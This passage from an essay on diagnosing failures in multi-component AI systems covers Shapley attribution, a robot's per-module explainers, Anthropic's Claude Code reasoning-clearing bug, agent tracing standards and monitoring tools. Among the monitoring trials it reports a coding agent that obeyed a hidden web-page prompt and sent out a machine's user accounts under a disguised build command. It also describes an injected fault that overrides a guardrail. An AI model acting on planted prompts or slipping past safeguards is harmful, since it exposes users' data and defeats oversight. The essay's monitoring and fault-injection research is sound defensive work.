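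In the counting example, the count gets worse by 2 if the engineer replaces the detector first, but better by 2 if the engineer replaces it after replacing the next model. The detector's average score is therefore 0, and the next model also scores 0 by the same reasoning. These scores can't distinguish the two models from components that have no effect.

The joint effect does appear in the calculation, but the averaging hides it. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, build a version of the Shapley value from interaction coefficients, which measure what a group contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. Let v be the improvement in the count, D the replacement of the detector and N the replacement of the next model. Then

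c(D, N) = v(D and N) − v(D) − v(N) + v(neither) = 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4

The Shapley value gives each component half of this 4 and adds its separate effect of −2, which makes 0.

In other cases each component gets some blame, but the scores still don't show what is wrong. Kästner and colleagues describe a blog with two plugins. One replaces "[:weather:]" with the weather and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the weather tag. The Shapley value gives each plugin half the blame, as it would for two unrelated plugins that each caused half the failures. The scores therefore don't show whether to change the plugins' order, as the clash requires, or to fix both plugins.

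So one score per component cannot represent a fault that exists only in a combination. Engineers can still use such scores to decide where to look first, and the scores are often good enough for this. In the captioning study, repairing the detector, language model and reranker separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points. The sum, 27.5, is close to the 29.1 points gained by repairing all three together. An engineer with a limited budget would have been right to start with the reranker, even though some individual repairs made results worse.

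Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) provide further support in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*. Their method chooses a language model for each module by estimating how well that module would perform, and improved accuracy by 5% to 70% over using the same model throughout. Their mathematical guarantee assumes improving one module never harms another. They admit this is not always true, but the method still worked well.

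How well separate scores predict a joint result also depends on what people measure. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested systems that search documents before answering a question. The separate effects of the three best changes to retrieval predicted a 47% gain in retrieval quality, but a system combining them gained only 17%, perhaps because the changes partly did the same job. For faithfulness (whether the documents support the answer), the separate effects predicted a 28% gain and the best system achieved 32%.

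It therefore seems sensible to use separate scores to decide what to fix first, rerun the whole system after each fix, and try repairs in pairs when one backfires. Three components give only three pairs to try. Levy and colleagues had eight stages, which give 28 pairs, and even 167 configurations were too few to estimate all the interactions directly.

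## A home robot explained module by module

An engineer can use a score to decide which component to look at first, but someone who asks a robot why it came back without the coffee wants an answer in words. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2024) proposed giving each component its own explainer, a program that answers questions about that component by whatever method suits it. A single interface would pass the user's questions to the explainers, so the user wouldn't need to know how the system is divided up. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system on a real robot, and it worked well. Of the eight cases, this one is the most favourable to layered explanation.

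### Five modules, five explainers

The robot, a wheeled service robot called TIAGo, fetched objects, delivered messages and talked to people in a studio apartment. Each of its five components, which Love and colleagues call modules, had a different kind of explainer.

| Module | Stated job | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Turn a request into a sequence of skills | A language model reads the request, the plan, any errors in it and the status of each skill |
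| Navigation | Drive to a room | A language model reads the navigation logs, with examples of what typical failures look like |
| Asking for help | Find a person, approach, ask, and confirm that they helped | A causal model works out what change would have made the skill succeed |
| Speech | Say a sentence aloud | A fixed template reports that the sentence ran out of time |
| Pizza recommender | Choose a pizza from the available ingredients | LIME, a standard method for ranking a model's inputs by influence, finds the ingredient that mattered most |

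A selector sends each question to one explainer. It first checks the most recent plan. If the plan is invalid, it picks the planner's explainer, and if a skill failed, it picks that skill's explainer. If it finds neither problem, a language model reads the question and picks the explainer that seems to fit. The selector also tells the chosen explainer which task the question concerns, when the task ran and how each skill ended. The selector has a rough record of the whole run, so the explainers don't work entirely alone.

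### The test

Love and colleagues staged 20 situations: eight about asking for help, six about navigation, four about planning, and one each about speech and pizza. They put obstacles in the robot's way, shortened the time limit for speech, and replaced the planner's output with bad plans. In two situations nothing went wrong and the user was just curious, for example about the robot's speed. They recorded three versions of each situation, for a total of 60 runs. Each run had three questions, ranging from "What happened?" to "Why did it take you so long?", for a total of 180.

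The study compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One was a single language model that read all the logs and settings available to HEXAR. The other ran all five explainers on every question and had a language model merge their answers.

Three of the paper's authors judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them. An answer counted as accurate if it gave the root cause and contained nothing false.

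| | HEXAR | Single model | Merged explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause found | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| False statement present | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Accurate overall | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

Outside judges would have been better, but the three disagreed on only about 1% of answers, so I doubt that bias explains much of the gap.

The choice of language model may matter more. The test used phi4 for every language model, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and a much stronger model might do better when given all the logs at once.

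### Why merging the answers added errors

The merged explainers found the root cause nearly as often as HEXAR did. But about a quarter of their answers gave the right cause and then added something false, compared with about 4% of HEXAR's.

In one run the robot failed to bring some coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. HEXAR gave this reason. The merged answer gave it too, but also reported an error that was not in the plan, saying that the robot had tried to go straight to the living room without first collecting the coffee from the kitchen.

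Love and colleagues trace most of these errors to the planner's explainer, which repeatedly reported problems that did not exist. This probably happened because merging puts the question to every explainer, including those whose modules worked properly. A language model asked why the coffee never came, with little information besides the plan, will tend to blame the plan. The model that merged the answers couldn't easily catch the mistake, because it was told only to select the relevant information, and an invented planning error looks relevant. An engineer who believed the merged answer might have started repairing a planner that worked. Gilpin's method at least ranks priorities for settling conflicts between subsystems.

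### What the test leaves out

Love and colleagues staged the faults, so they knew where each one lay. They assigned each situation to one relevant module and wrote down a minimal root cause for it. The 93% therefore measures how well HEXAR explains faults within a single module, and is weak evidence of how well it explains failures between modules.

Two situations come closer to an interface failure. In one, poor navigation makes the robot approach a person awkwardly. The fault is inside navigation but shows up in another skill, and flawless navigation would remove it. In the other, the robot approaches awkwardly because its estimate of the person's position is too uncertain. That could be an interface failure if detection reports its uncertainty accurately and the approach step doesn't take it into account. But both steps belong to the asking-for-help module, whose explainer has a ready-made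 message for uncertain detections. HEXAR can explain this problem because its developers foresaw it and put both steps inside one module.

The charging robot is arguably a better example. The planner made a sensible plan, the navigation module correctly kept the robot still, and the robot never delivered the coffee. HEXAR's answer is enough for the user, who can unplug the robot. An engineer might also ask why the planner told a charging robot to go to the kitchen, and none of the five explainers is meant to answer that. As with the hotel agent's dates, whether the planner was at fault depends on whether anyone had specified that it should check if the robot was charging.

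The selector chose the wrong explainer only once in 180 questions. The robot was supposed to deliver a book, but its plan left out the step of driving to the living room. For the question "Why didn't you go to the living room?", the selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information rather than inventing a reason.

One error in 180 is an excellent record, but interface failures will often look like this one, with every component reporting success. Navigation had never been told to go to the living room, so it had not failed. The selector's first rule therefore found no failure, and the choice depended on the wording of the question. Winikoff had anticipated this difficulty. A system can answer "Why did you do X?" by labelling each action with the module that chose it, but to answer "Why did you not do Y?" it must work out which module might have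 chosen Y.

Even when a skill fails, it may not be the one that caused the problem. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote and revised programs for simulated robots. In one task, the robot had to hang up a wrench. When the agent learned only how each attempt had ended, it kept rewriting the final reaching movement, and the robot succeeded in 7% of new trials. The actual error was an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. When the feedback included what each skill had returned and changed, success rose to 90%. A selector that goes by the failed skill could easily focus on the wrong step, as the agent did without that feedback.

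More detail did not always help. In the syringe-packing task, the final scene already showed what had gone wrong, and feedback on the whole attempt did better than feedback on each skill (90% against 50%).

Love and colleagues acknowledge that their explainers depended on one another only to a limited extent, and suggest letting explainers call each other in future. In Winikoff's proposal, an answer can similarly refer to another module, and the user can follow the reference with a further question. This might expose the hotel agent's mistake. The booking tool's explanation would be that it reserved 3 May because the planner sent 05/03, and a user who followed the references back would reach a conference programme that lists the date as 5 March. Every answer would be correct, so the user would have to notice that the two dates differ. Winikoff leaves open what to do when no single component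 is responsible, for example when several agents interact under a shared protocol.

### Do component explanations add up?

Zhu and colleagues, writing in the same month as Love and colleagues, argue that component explanations can show why a system took a particular action but not why a whole sequence of actions failed.

Zhu and colleagues also object to dividing credit among components with SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value. SHAP needs a score for every subset of the parts, but a robot without perception can't do anything, so its score is meaningless. This is a fair objection to removing components, but a weaker one to replacing their outputs, as Nushi and colleagues did with the captioning system. Zhu and colleagues add that when a busy system handles many requests at once, an engineer may face thousands of component explanations without knowing which belong to the failed request.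 HEXAR's test avoided this problem by recording one task at a time.

Their evidence is thin. They ran no experiment, and their example of a perception error that surfaces seven steps later is hypothetical. Otherwise they rely on other people's studies. One, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, found that reasoning models mentioned the factors they had used in only 25% to 39% of cases. That is a good reason to distrust a model's account of itself, but it doesn't show that accurate accounts of several components would fail to combine into an accurate account of the whole system.

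HEXAR is evidence against the strongest version of Zhu and colleagues' claim. Users asked about whole tasks, with questions such as "Why didn't you bring it?", and an explanation of one module was usually enough. But Zhu and colleagues also predicted that combining explanations from different components would be hard, and the results from the merged explainers support this. HEXAR did well partly because it never had to combine explanations.

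*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Zhu and colleagues' paper, provides some of the missing data. The researchers had a language model check complete records of agents' runs for six kinds of problem. On airline customer-service tasks, the clearest warning sign was an agent losing track of the current state of the task, such as which booking it was changing. The model found this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

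They also used SHAP to estimate how much each kind of problem mattered across all the runs. It gave a plausible ranking but could not identify what had gone wrong in a particular run. This is only weak evidence for looking at whole runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but another table in the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes. On a second set of 33 web tasks, the same problem was no more common in failed runs, but only two runs succeeded, so that comparison means little. Because the failures were not staged, the judge's diagnoses could not be checked against known causes. The study also did not test a set of component explainers like HEXAR's.

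### Explaining the whole system from outside

Another option is to look for causes in the system's surroundings without examining any of its components. Elimelech and colleagues did this for sufficient causes, and *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* adds necessary ones. In both, the possible causes are the obstacles on a simulated car's track, and an explanation can include only the obstacles it needs.

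In one crash, the car hit obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the crash, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6, so each set was a sufficient explanation. Someone who knew only the first set might have removed obstacle 3, but that alone did not prevent the crash. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together did, which made those two a necessary explanation.

Each check takes a simulation run, and 19 obstacles have 524,288 possible subsets. The October paper's algorithm starts with 50 random removals. It gives each obstacle a responsibility of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set it has found that includes the obstacle and changes the outcome when removed. It then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash disappears, and looks for a smaller set whose removal also prevents the crash. This took between 52 and 2,305 runs, depending on the track and the number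 of obstacles. Trying subsets from smallest to largest took between 159 and 3,169 runs.

Given a good enough simulator, such a method could identify the charger as a necessary cause for the home robot without inspecting any module. It would not help with the undelivered book, because the algorithm assumes that removing every obstacle prevents the failure, and nothing in the apartment caused the planner to omit a step. Even when the method works, it identifies only things in the surroundings, so an engineer can't use it to determine which component to change.

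Varying the system's input instead of removing obstacles might still help engineers expose an interface failure. If they gave the hotel agent conferences on different dates, it would book 5 May correctly, reject 20 March and turn 5 March into 3 May. Those results would suggest that the day and month were being swapped, and engineers would not need to open the retriever or the booking tool to see this.

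## Claude Code in 2026: a bug between the product, the API and the model's reasoning

In spring 2026, the AI company Anthropic had to track down a real fault in its coding agent, Claude Code, unlike the staged faults in the home robot. Users had complained for weeks that the agent forgot things, repeated itself and made careless edits. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes: a lower default for how hard the model thinks, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less.

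### What the agent sends on every turn

Claude Code is ordinary software that runs on the user's computer. It sends requests to a Claude model through Anthropic's API, the service that gives programs access to the models, and carries out the edits and commands in the model's replies. The model keeps no memory between requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code therefore re-sends the whole conversation each time: the system prompt (its standing instructions), project details, all earlier messages and tool results, and the new message. The history normally also includes the model's reasoning, the text it writes before acting, so that the model can later see why it made an edit.

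Prompt caching keeps this affordable. The API stores its work on recent requests and reuses it when a new request starts exactly the same way. If a single word differs, the API has to reprocess everything after it. For subscribers within their plan's limits, the main conversation's cache expires after an hour without a request.

Resuming a session after a longer break can therefore require a lot of reprocessing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which one new message makes the API process 900,000 tokens (word fragments) again. In the Hacker News thread on *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a user reported that resuming a 950,000-token session used 5% of their session allowance and 1% of their weekly allowance.

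Anthropic wanted to reduce this cost by shortening the history. Once the cache had expired, doing so would not cause an extra miss, and the API would have less to process. In a reply to the Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny wrote that the team had tried removing old tool results, old messages and old reasoning, and that removing reasoning worked best. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour.

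### How one clearing became many

Claude Code cleared the reasoning by adding a setting to its request that made the API keep only the most recent block. It should have added the setting once per long break, but after the first one it added the setting to every request for the rest of the session.

Suppose a user sends three messages, leaves for 90 minutes and then sends four more. The last two columns list the earlier turns whose reasoning reaches the model.

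| Message | Intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| *90-minute break* | | |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |

Anthropic planned to "resume sending full reasoning history" after the first clearing. The table is based on the assumption that this meant keeping all new reasoning from then on, without restoring what had been cleared.

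The first message after the break looks correct, and the problem starts with the second. Suppose that at message 4 the model works out that a two-second delay in some payment code has to stay because the bank rejects faster requests. At message 6 the model still receives the code, the commands it ran and its visible replies. Unless one of those replies mentioned the bank, the model no longer has the reason for the delay and might delete the delay as a waste of time.

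None of this produced an error. Every request was valid, and the model had enough history to continue the task. The problem got worse if the user sent a follow-up message while the model was using a tool. The message counted as a new turn, so the API dropped even the reasoning behind the work in progress.

The repeated clearing also caused cache misses. Each request lacked a block of reasoning that the previous one had contained, so the two matched only up to that point. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a user's analysis, estimated costs at $1.50 per million tokens read from the cache and $18.75 per million tokens processed and written to it. At those rates, processing 100,000 tokens of files and tool results after the missing block would cost about $1.88 instead of $0.15. Subscribers don't pay by the token, but their usage limits reflect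 such costs. Anthropic believes these misses explain separate complaints about limits running out too quickly, though it published no figures.

### Why the checks missed it

The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after shipping the change.

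Anthropic's post explains this partly by saying that the bug needed a session left idle for over an hour, which it calls a corner case. Such sessions may be rare in tests, since few people would let a test wait an hour and then send several messages, but they are more common among users. In a blog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

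Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff. One was a server-side experiment with message queuing that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the builds meant for customers. Anthropic did not explain how a change to the display affected what the API deleted, or report how many users' sessions had the bug.

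The cache misses might have revealed the bug sooner. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the Claude Code team as saying that it ran alerts on the cache hit rate and treated low rates as incidents. *The 5-Hour Quota, Boris's Tweet, and What the Source Code Actually Reveals* (Barazany, 2026) describes a 728-line diagnostic in Claude Code's source that checked every call for unexpected misses and tried to identify the cause. Anthropic has not said whether the alerts or the diagnostic flagged the problem. An average hit rate over all users could easily hide a problem in a minority of sessions, and a diagnostic might treat a miss as expected when it follows a deliberate deletion.

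Anthropic says that users led it to the three problems by sending feedback from inside the product or posting specific, reproducible examples online.

### The explanations people had at the time

Until 23 April, most explanations blamed one setting or component. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) linked the complaints to the lower default effort, which was one cause, but Anthropic had reversed that change a week earlier. On 12 April, in the thread on cmaster11's *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (2026), Cherny attributed fast-draining limits mainly to users who resumed old sessions with very long histories, and to those who ran many plugins or background agents. Cherny added that the team had ruled out other regressions in the software around the model. But Anthropic had fixed one two days earlier, and later named it as the likely cause of the fast-draining limits.

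Users had also analysed their own logs. The press attributed the best-known analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD who, according to VibeCodeHQ, filed it as a GitHub issue in early April. Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik posted the original, which contains the prices given above. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from Vanik's logs of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. In the first two weeks, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit. By mid-March it read 2.0, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read had risen from 6.2% to 33.7%.

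These changes are large, but they provide almost no evidence about the caching bug. The logs end six days after the bug shipped, and the number of reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Vanik had also gone from running at most three sessions at a time to ten or more, across more projects, so the work was different.

The analysis blamed a feature, introduced in early March, that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that the feature affected only the display. When it was on, the logs on users' computers did not contain the reasoning, so hidden reasoning could look like missing reasoning in an analysis of those logs. Vanik tried to allow for this by estimating the length of the hidden reasoning from a signature stored beside it. For the February decline, Cherny pointed to a setting introduced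 on 9 February that let the model set the length of its own reasoning. That change fits the timing better than anything in the April post.

Even a careful reader of these logs would have struggled to see the deletions. *Context editing*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that the API clears reasoning on the server before the text reaches the model, while the program on the user's side keeps the full history. A user's copy of the conversation could therefore look complete even though the model had received much less.

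But the evidence did pass between the two. The same page describes a field in each API response that counts the turns whose reasoning the API has cleared. If the field already worked this way in March, a trace that stored it would have shown a clearing on every turn after the break. Cache figures are useful for the same reason. In July, a fault in LiteLLM, a gateway that some companies place between Claude Code and Amazon's servers, cut customers' cache hit rates from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. Replies stayed correct while teams' daily spending doubled or tripled (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026, *Incident Report*).

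Cache figures alone aren't enough to identify the cause, however. recca0120 (2026), in *I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs*, found that the lifetime of some cached text had fallen from an hour to five minutes on 6 March. This separate change could also make users reach their limits faster, and they had no easy way to tell the two causes apart. Claude Code now shows users its cache hit ratio and, where it can, the likely cause of the last miss.

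### Testing automated review afterwards

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. When given the code repositories needed for complete context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic responded by adding support for extra repositories in its reviews.

It makes sense that this would help, because a reviewer who sees only Claude Code's side sees a program switching on a setting. To recognise the danger, the reviewer may also need to know that the API acts on the setting every time it arrives, and that the model relies on the reasoning the API then removes.

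The test doesn't establish this, though. Anthropic reported no run without the extra repositories, so Opus 4.7 might have found the bug anyway. If Opus 4.6 had the same repositories, as the wording suggests, then seeing both sides was not enough for the weaker model. The test also covered only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which changes contained it and which repositories mattered. In ordinary use, a reviewer has to choose the relevant code without that knowledge. Anthropic also did not report a false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that raises many false alarms might be ignored even when it finds the bug. A much more informative test would run both models with and without the extra code on a few dozen old bugs and some harmless changes.

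### Which of the three were interface failures?

Anthropic places the caching bug "at the intersection" of Claude Code's management of the history, the API and the model's reasoning. Its effects crossed all three, but the fault itself was probably inside Claude Code. A correct version would have sent the setting only once, and the API would have cleared the reasoning only once. The bug is therefore more like the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data than the Polar Lander's landing legs, because one component passed on something it was not supposed to.

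A test of Claude Code alone could have caught the bug. An engineer could have simulated an hour passing, sent three messages and counted how many requests carried the setting, without running a model. The bug would count as an interface failure if its programmer had wrongly believed that the API would apply the setting once and then ignore it. Anthropic described the bug as an implementation error, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

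Every component behaved as intended when the default effort was lowered, so the change was not an interface failure. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company accepted that tradeoff. Users disliked the result, most never changed the setting, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

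The word limit is the best candidate of the three. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy. It allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

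The instruction was clear, and there is no sign that the models failed to follow it. The mistake seems to have been assuming that a word limit would affect only the length of the text, not the quality of the code. Anthropic did not explain the mechanism. One possibility is that the models partly work out what to do next in the text between tool calls. The evidence for the drop is limited, because a broad set of evaluations will sometimes show a 3% difference by chance. A drop in both models makes that less likely.

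According to Anthropic, the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Anthropic now tests every prompt change on each model and continues to measure the effect of individual lines. Removing one line from the full prompt can reveal a line that is harmful only alongside others. But this test can miss two lines that each cause the same harm, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

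## Agent traces: what they record of the exchange between components

The API figures that might have exposed the Claude Code bug are the kind of information developers usually keep in a trace, the record of one run. A trace that held everything components sent one another would expose many interface failures, but by default, traces usually record much less.

### How a trace fits together

A trace consists of *spans*, one for each timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has a name, a start time, a duration, a status that shows whether the step ended in an error, and attributes (named fields such as the model used). It also has identifiers for itself, the whole trace, and its parent, which is the step that started it. Software uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, with each step placed under the one that started it.

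Linking spans is easy inside one program, because the program keeps track of which step is under way. When one program sends work to another, the sender has to put the trace identifier and its own span identifier into the message, and the receiver has to copy them into its own spans. Engineers call this context propagation. If either program fails to do this, the receiver starts a new trace. Both records may then be complete, but nothing connects them. If a coding agent ran 40 times in one afternoon, an engineer has to guess from the times which of those runs came from a particular plan.

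Engineers developed tracing for large distributed systems, in which one request may pass through many machines. Wong and Chen (2026) recount in *ExecWeave* that Google's Dapper showed tracing could reconstruct a request's path with little overhead, and that X-Trace carried identifiers across different protocols and layers.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models. The standard operation names also include ones for running a tool and retrieving documents.

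The span for invoking an agent has four levels of requirement:

| Level | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Always required | Name of the operation; name of the model's provider |
| Required if available or applicable | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model requested; type of error |
| Recommended | Number of tokens in and out; why the model stopped |
| Only if the developer opts in | Messages sent to the model |

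The required fields show that an agent ran and which provider's model it used. The recording software infers the provider's name, which may be wrong because many companies offer their models through OpenAI's request format.

Almost everything one component sends another falls under the last level. According to *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026), the model's replies, its system instructions and the arguments of tool calls are also optional, and the setting that controls them defaults to recording no content.

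The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). On 4 December Holloran found that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means field names can change.

The same field can also hold figures that mean different things. Under the conventions, the number of input tokens should include tokens read from the supplier's cache. OpenAI's count includes them, but Anthropic's leaves them out. If each supplier receives the same 100,000-token request, with 95,000 tokens cached, a developer who copies each supplier's figure into the field will record 100,000 for OpenAI and 5,000 for Anthropic. The cost chart will then make Anthropic look 20 times cheaper. Both suppliers counted correctly by their own definitions,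 so this is an interface failure inside the trace.

Holloran recommends adding Anthropic's separate cache figures to get a comparable total. That fixes the chart, but the total alone would have hidden Claude Code's cache misses, because a miss changes how the API processes the tokens, not how many there are. To see the misses, an engineer would have needed the breakdown, which the conventions recommend but don't require.

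### One run, seen three ways

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates its tracing tool on a small system. A planner makes one model call and sends its plan to a coder, which makes another to produce the answer. We can see what a trace can miss by giving the coder a shell tool, which runs commands on the computer.

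A user asks these agents to delete the old build folder of an online shop. The coder sends the tool the command "rm -r build", which deletes the folder named "build" inside the folder where the command runs. The coder assumes the command will run in the shop's folder, but the tool runs every command in the folder it was launched from, which belongs to a different website. The tool deletes that website's build folder and leaves the shop's untouched.

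| Step | Timing and status | Message content | Effects on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner calls model | 2.9 s, no error | "Delete the shop's old build folder" | – |
| Planner sends plan to coder | 0.1 s, no error | The same sentence | – |
| Coder calls model | 2.6 s, no error | Model requests "rm -r build" | – |
| Coder calls shell tool | 0.3 s, no error | "rm -r build"; finished | Process deletes /work/website/build |
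| Coder calls model again | 2.2 s, no error | "The shop's old build folder is gone" | – |

If the trace records only timings and status, it is a layered explanation. It shows that the planner planned, the coder delegated, and the tool succeeded. This would help an engineer find a tool that timed out or a plan that never arrived, but it would not show this failure.

With the messages added, the engineer can follow the request from the plan to the command. Everything still looks right, because "build" is the correct name at every step. The hotel agent's messages would look just as consistent, since its booking tool confirmed the date as 05/03. An engineer might notice that no message specifies the starting folder, but probably only after starting to suspect the folder.

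The operating system's record contains the full path, so it shows the failure immediately, but not the cause. Somebody still has to work out that the coder and the tool assumed different starting folders.

Seyedghorban and colleagues offer a compromise between storing messages and leaving them out. Their tool can record a short preview of each message and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the message's text. If the sender's and receiver's hashes match, the message arrived unchanged. Comparing hashes would catch a message that lost its second half on the way, but not a misunderstanding like the one in the build-folder run, where every hash would match.

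### What the agent declared and what the machine did

An application's trace contains only what the application reports. If a tool starts a second program and that program changes a file, the trace may record neither event. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore observes agents from outside using eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system.

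AgentSight reads the agent's exchanges with its model where the encryption library handles them as plain text. Separately, it records which processes the agent starts, which files they open and which network connections they make. It links the two streams using three clues: which process started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply, and whether a filename, address or command from the reply reappears in the action. A second language model then checks the combined record for problems.

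In one trial of AgentSight, a coding agent had to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step. An ordinary application trace might have shown only that a script ran successfully. AgentSight condensed 521 events to 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another trial, AgentSight detected a research agent repeating the same failed web search.

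In the remaining trial, which is more relevant to interfaces, six coding agents worked on the same repository, and AgentSight showed that some were waiting and retrying because of locked files. Agents can obstruct one another this way without exchanging a message, so even a full record of their messages might not reveal it.

AgentSight slowed three tasks in Claude Code by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, an average of 2.9%. The slowdown is small, but the evidence that AgentSight finds problems is limited to these three trials, and Zheng and colleagues did not report how often the second model raises false alarms. They also describe the links between replies and actions as definitively causal, which seems too strong for a method that relies partly on timing.

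Wong and Chen are more cautious. ExecWeave treats a declared command as evidence that the agent asked for something, not that the machine did it. An optional step tries to match each command s to a process. K(s) is the set of observed processes that could match it, within at most three seconds:

- If K(s) contains exactly one process, ExecWeave links it to the command and labels the link as inferred and non-causal.
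- If K(s) contains none or several, it makes no link.

In artificial tests where several processes could have matched a command, ExecWeave correctly left the command unlinked, while a simpler rule that picked the nearest process made false links. But when the researchers left the true process out of the record and kept one lookalike, ExecWeave could link the command to the lookalike. If two coders deleted folders at the same moment and the record included only one process, an engineer could blame the wrong coder.

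Some processes are missing from such records. ExecWeave's portable version takes snapshots of the machine at intervals. It caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials with snapshots every 20 milliseconds, but never with snapshots every half second. Deleting a small folder can be just as quick. The portable version also detects changes to files without identifying the process responsible, so in the build-folder run it might show only that a folder had disappeared. A Linux version can attribute file operations to processes, but only for the processes it follows and the operations it supports.

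The portable version made three test jobs take 62%, 85% and 409% longer. These figures aren't comparable with AgentSight's, because the jobs mostly handled files and started processes, whereas AgentSight's agents probably spent much of their time waiting for a model. Wong and Chen also tried ExecWeave on one real run of several agents with a small local model. ExecWeave matched all three of the agents' process references to the process it had observed, so the method can work on a real system, but the study did not test whether it helps people find faults.

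### Finding faults that researchers injected

Two studies from August 2026 injected faults into agent systems. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could diagnose the faults from traces. They used five applications, including a database assistant and a book writer, in which three to five agents delegate work to one another. They recorded 25 runs for each of ten faults and 25 runs without a fault, then removed any markers of the injection.

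The strongest of the five models tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% expected from random guessing. It named the right component first in 31% of the runs where the fault had a definite location.

Three of the faults affected hand-offs between agents, and each had a close equivalent in a tool call. The table shows how often DeepSeek included the right fault among its top three guesses.

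| Fault | Hand-off between agents | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Delay of about 15 seconds | 7 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Work sent to the wrong recipient | 10 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Total | 40 of 75 | 38 of 75 |

DeepSeek identified hand-off faults about as often as similar faults in tool calls. Having an explicit error message made much more difference to this rate than where the fault occurred. The study reported location scores only for all faults combined, so it is unclear whether hand-off faults are harder to locate.

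The comparison also provides little evidence about faults inside components, because Zhang and colleagues injected faults at the boundary between an agent and whatever it was calling, including those they labelled as tool faults. In "output corruption", for example, the tool worked but the injector changed its response before the agent received it. This is probably the fault most like the hotel agent's wrong date, because the response can look plausible. DeepSeek included it among its top three guesses in only 4 of 25 runs. It did worse, at 1 of 25, when the injector overrode a guardrail (a safety check) to let a forbidden request through. The trace then recorded a pass, as it would for a harmless request.

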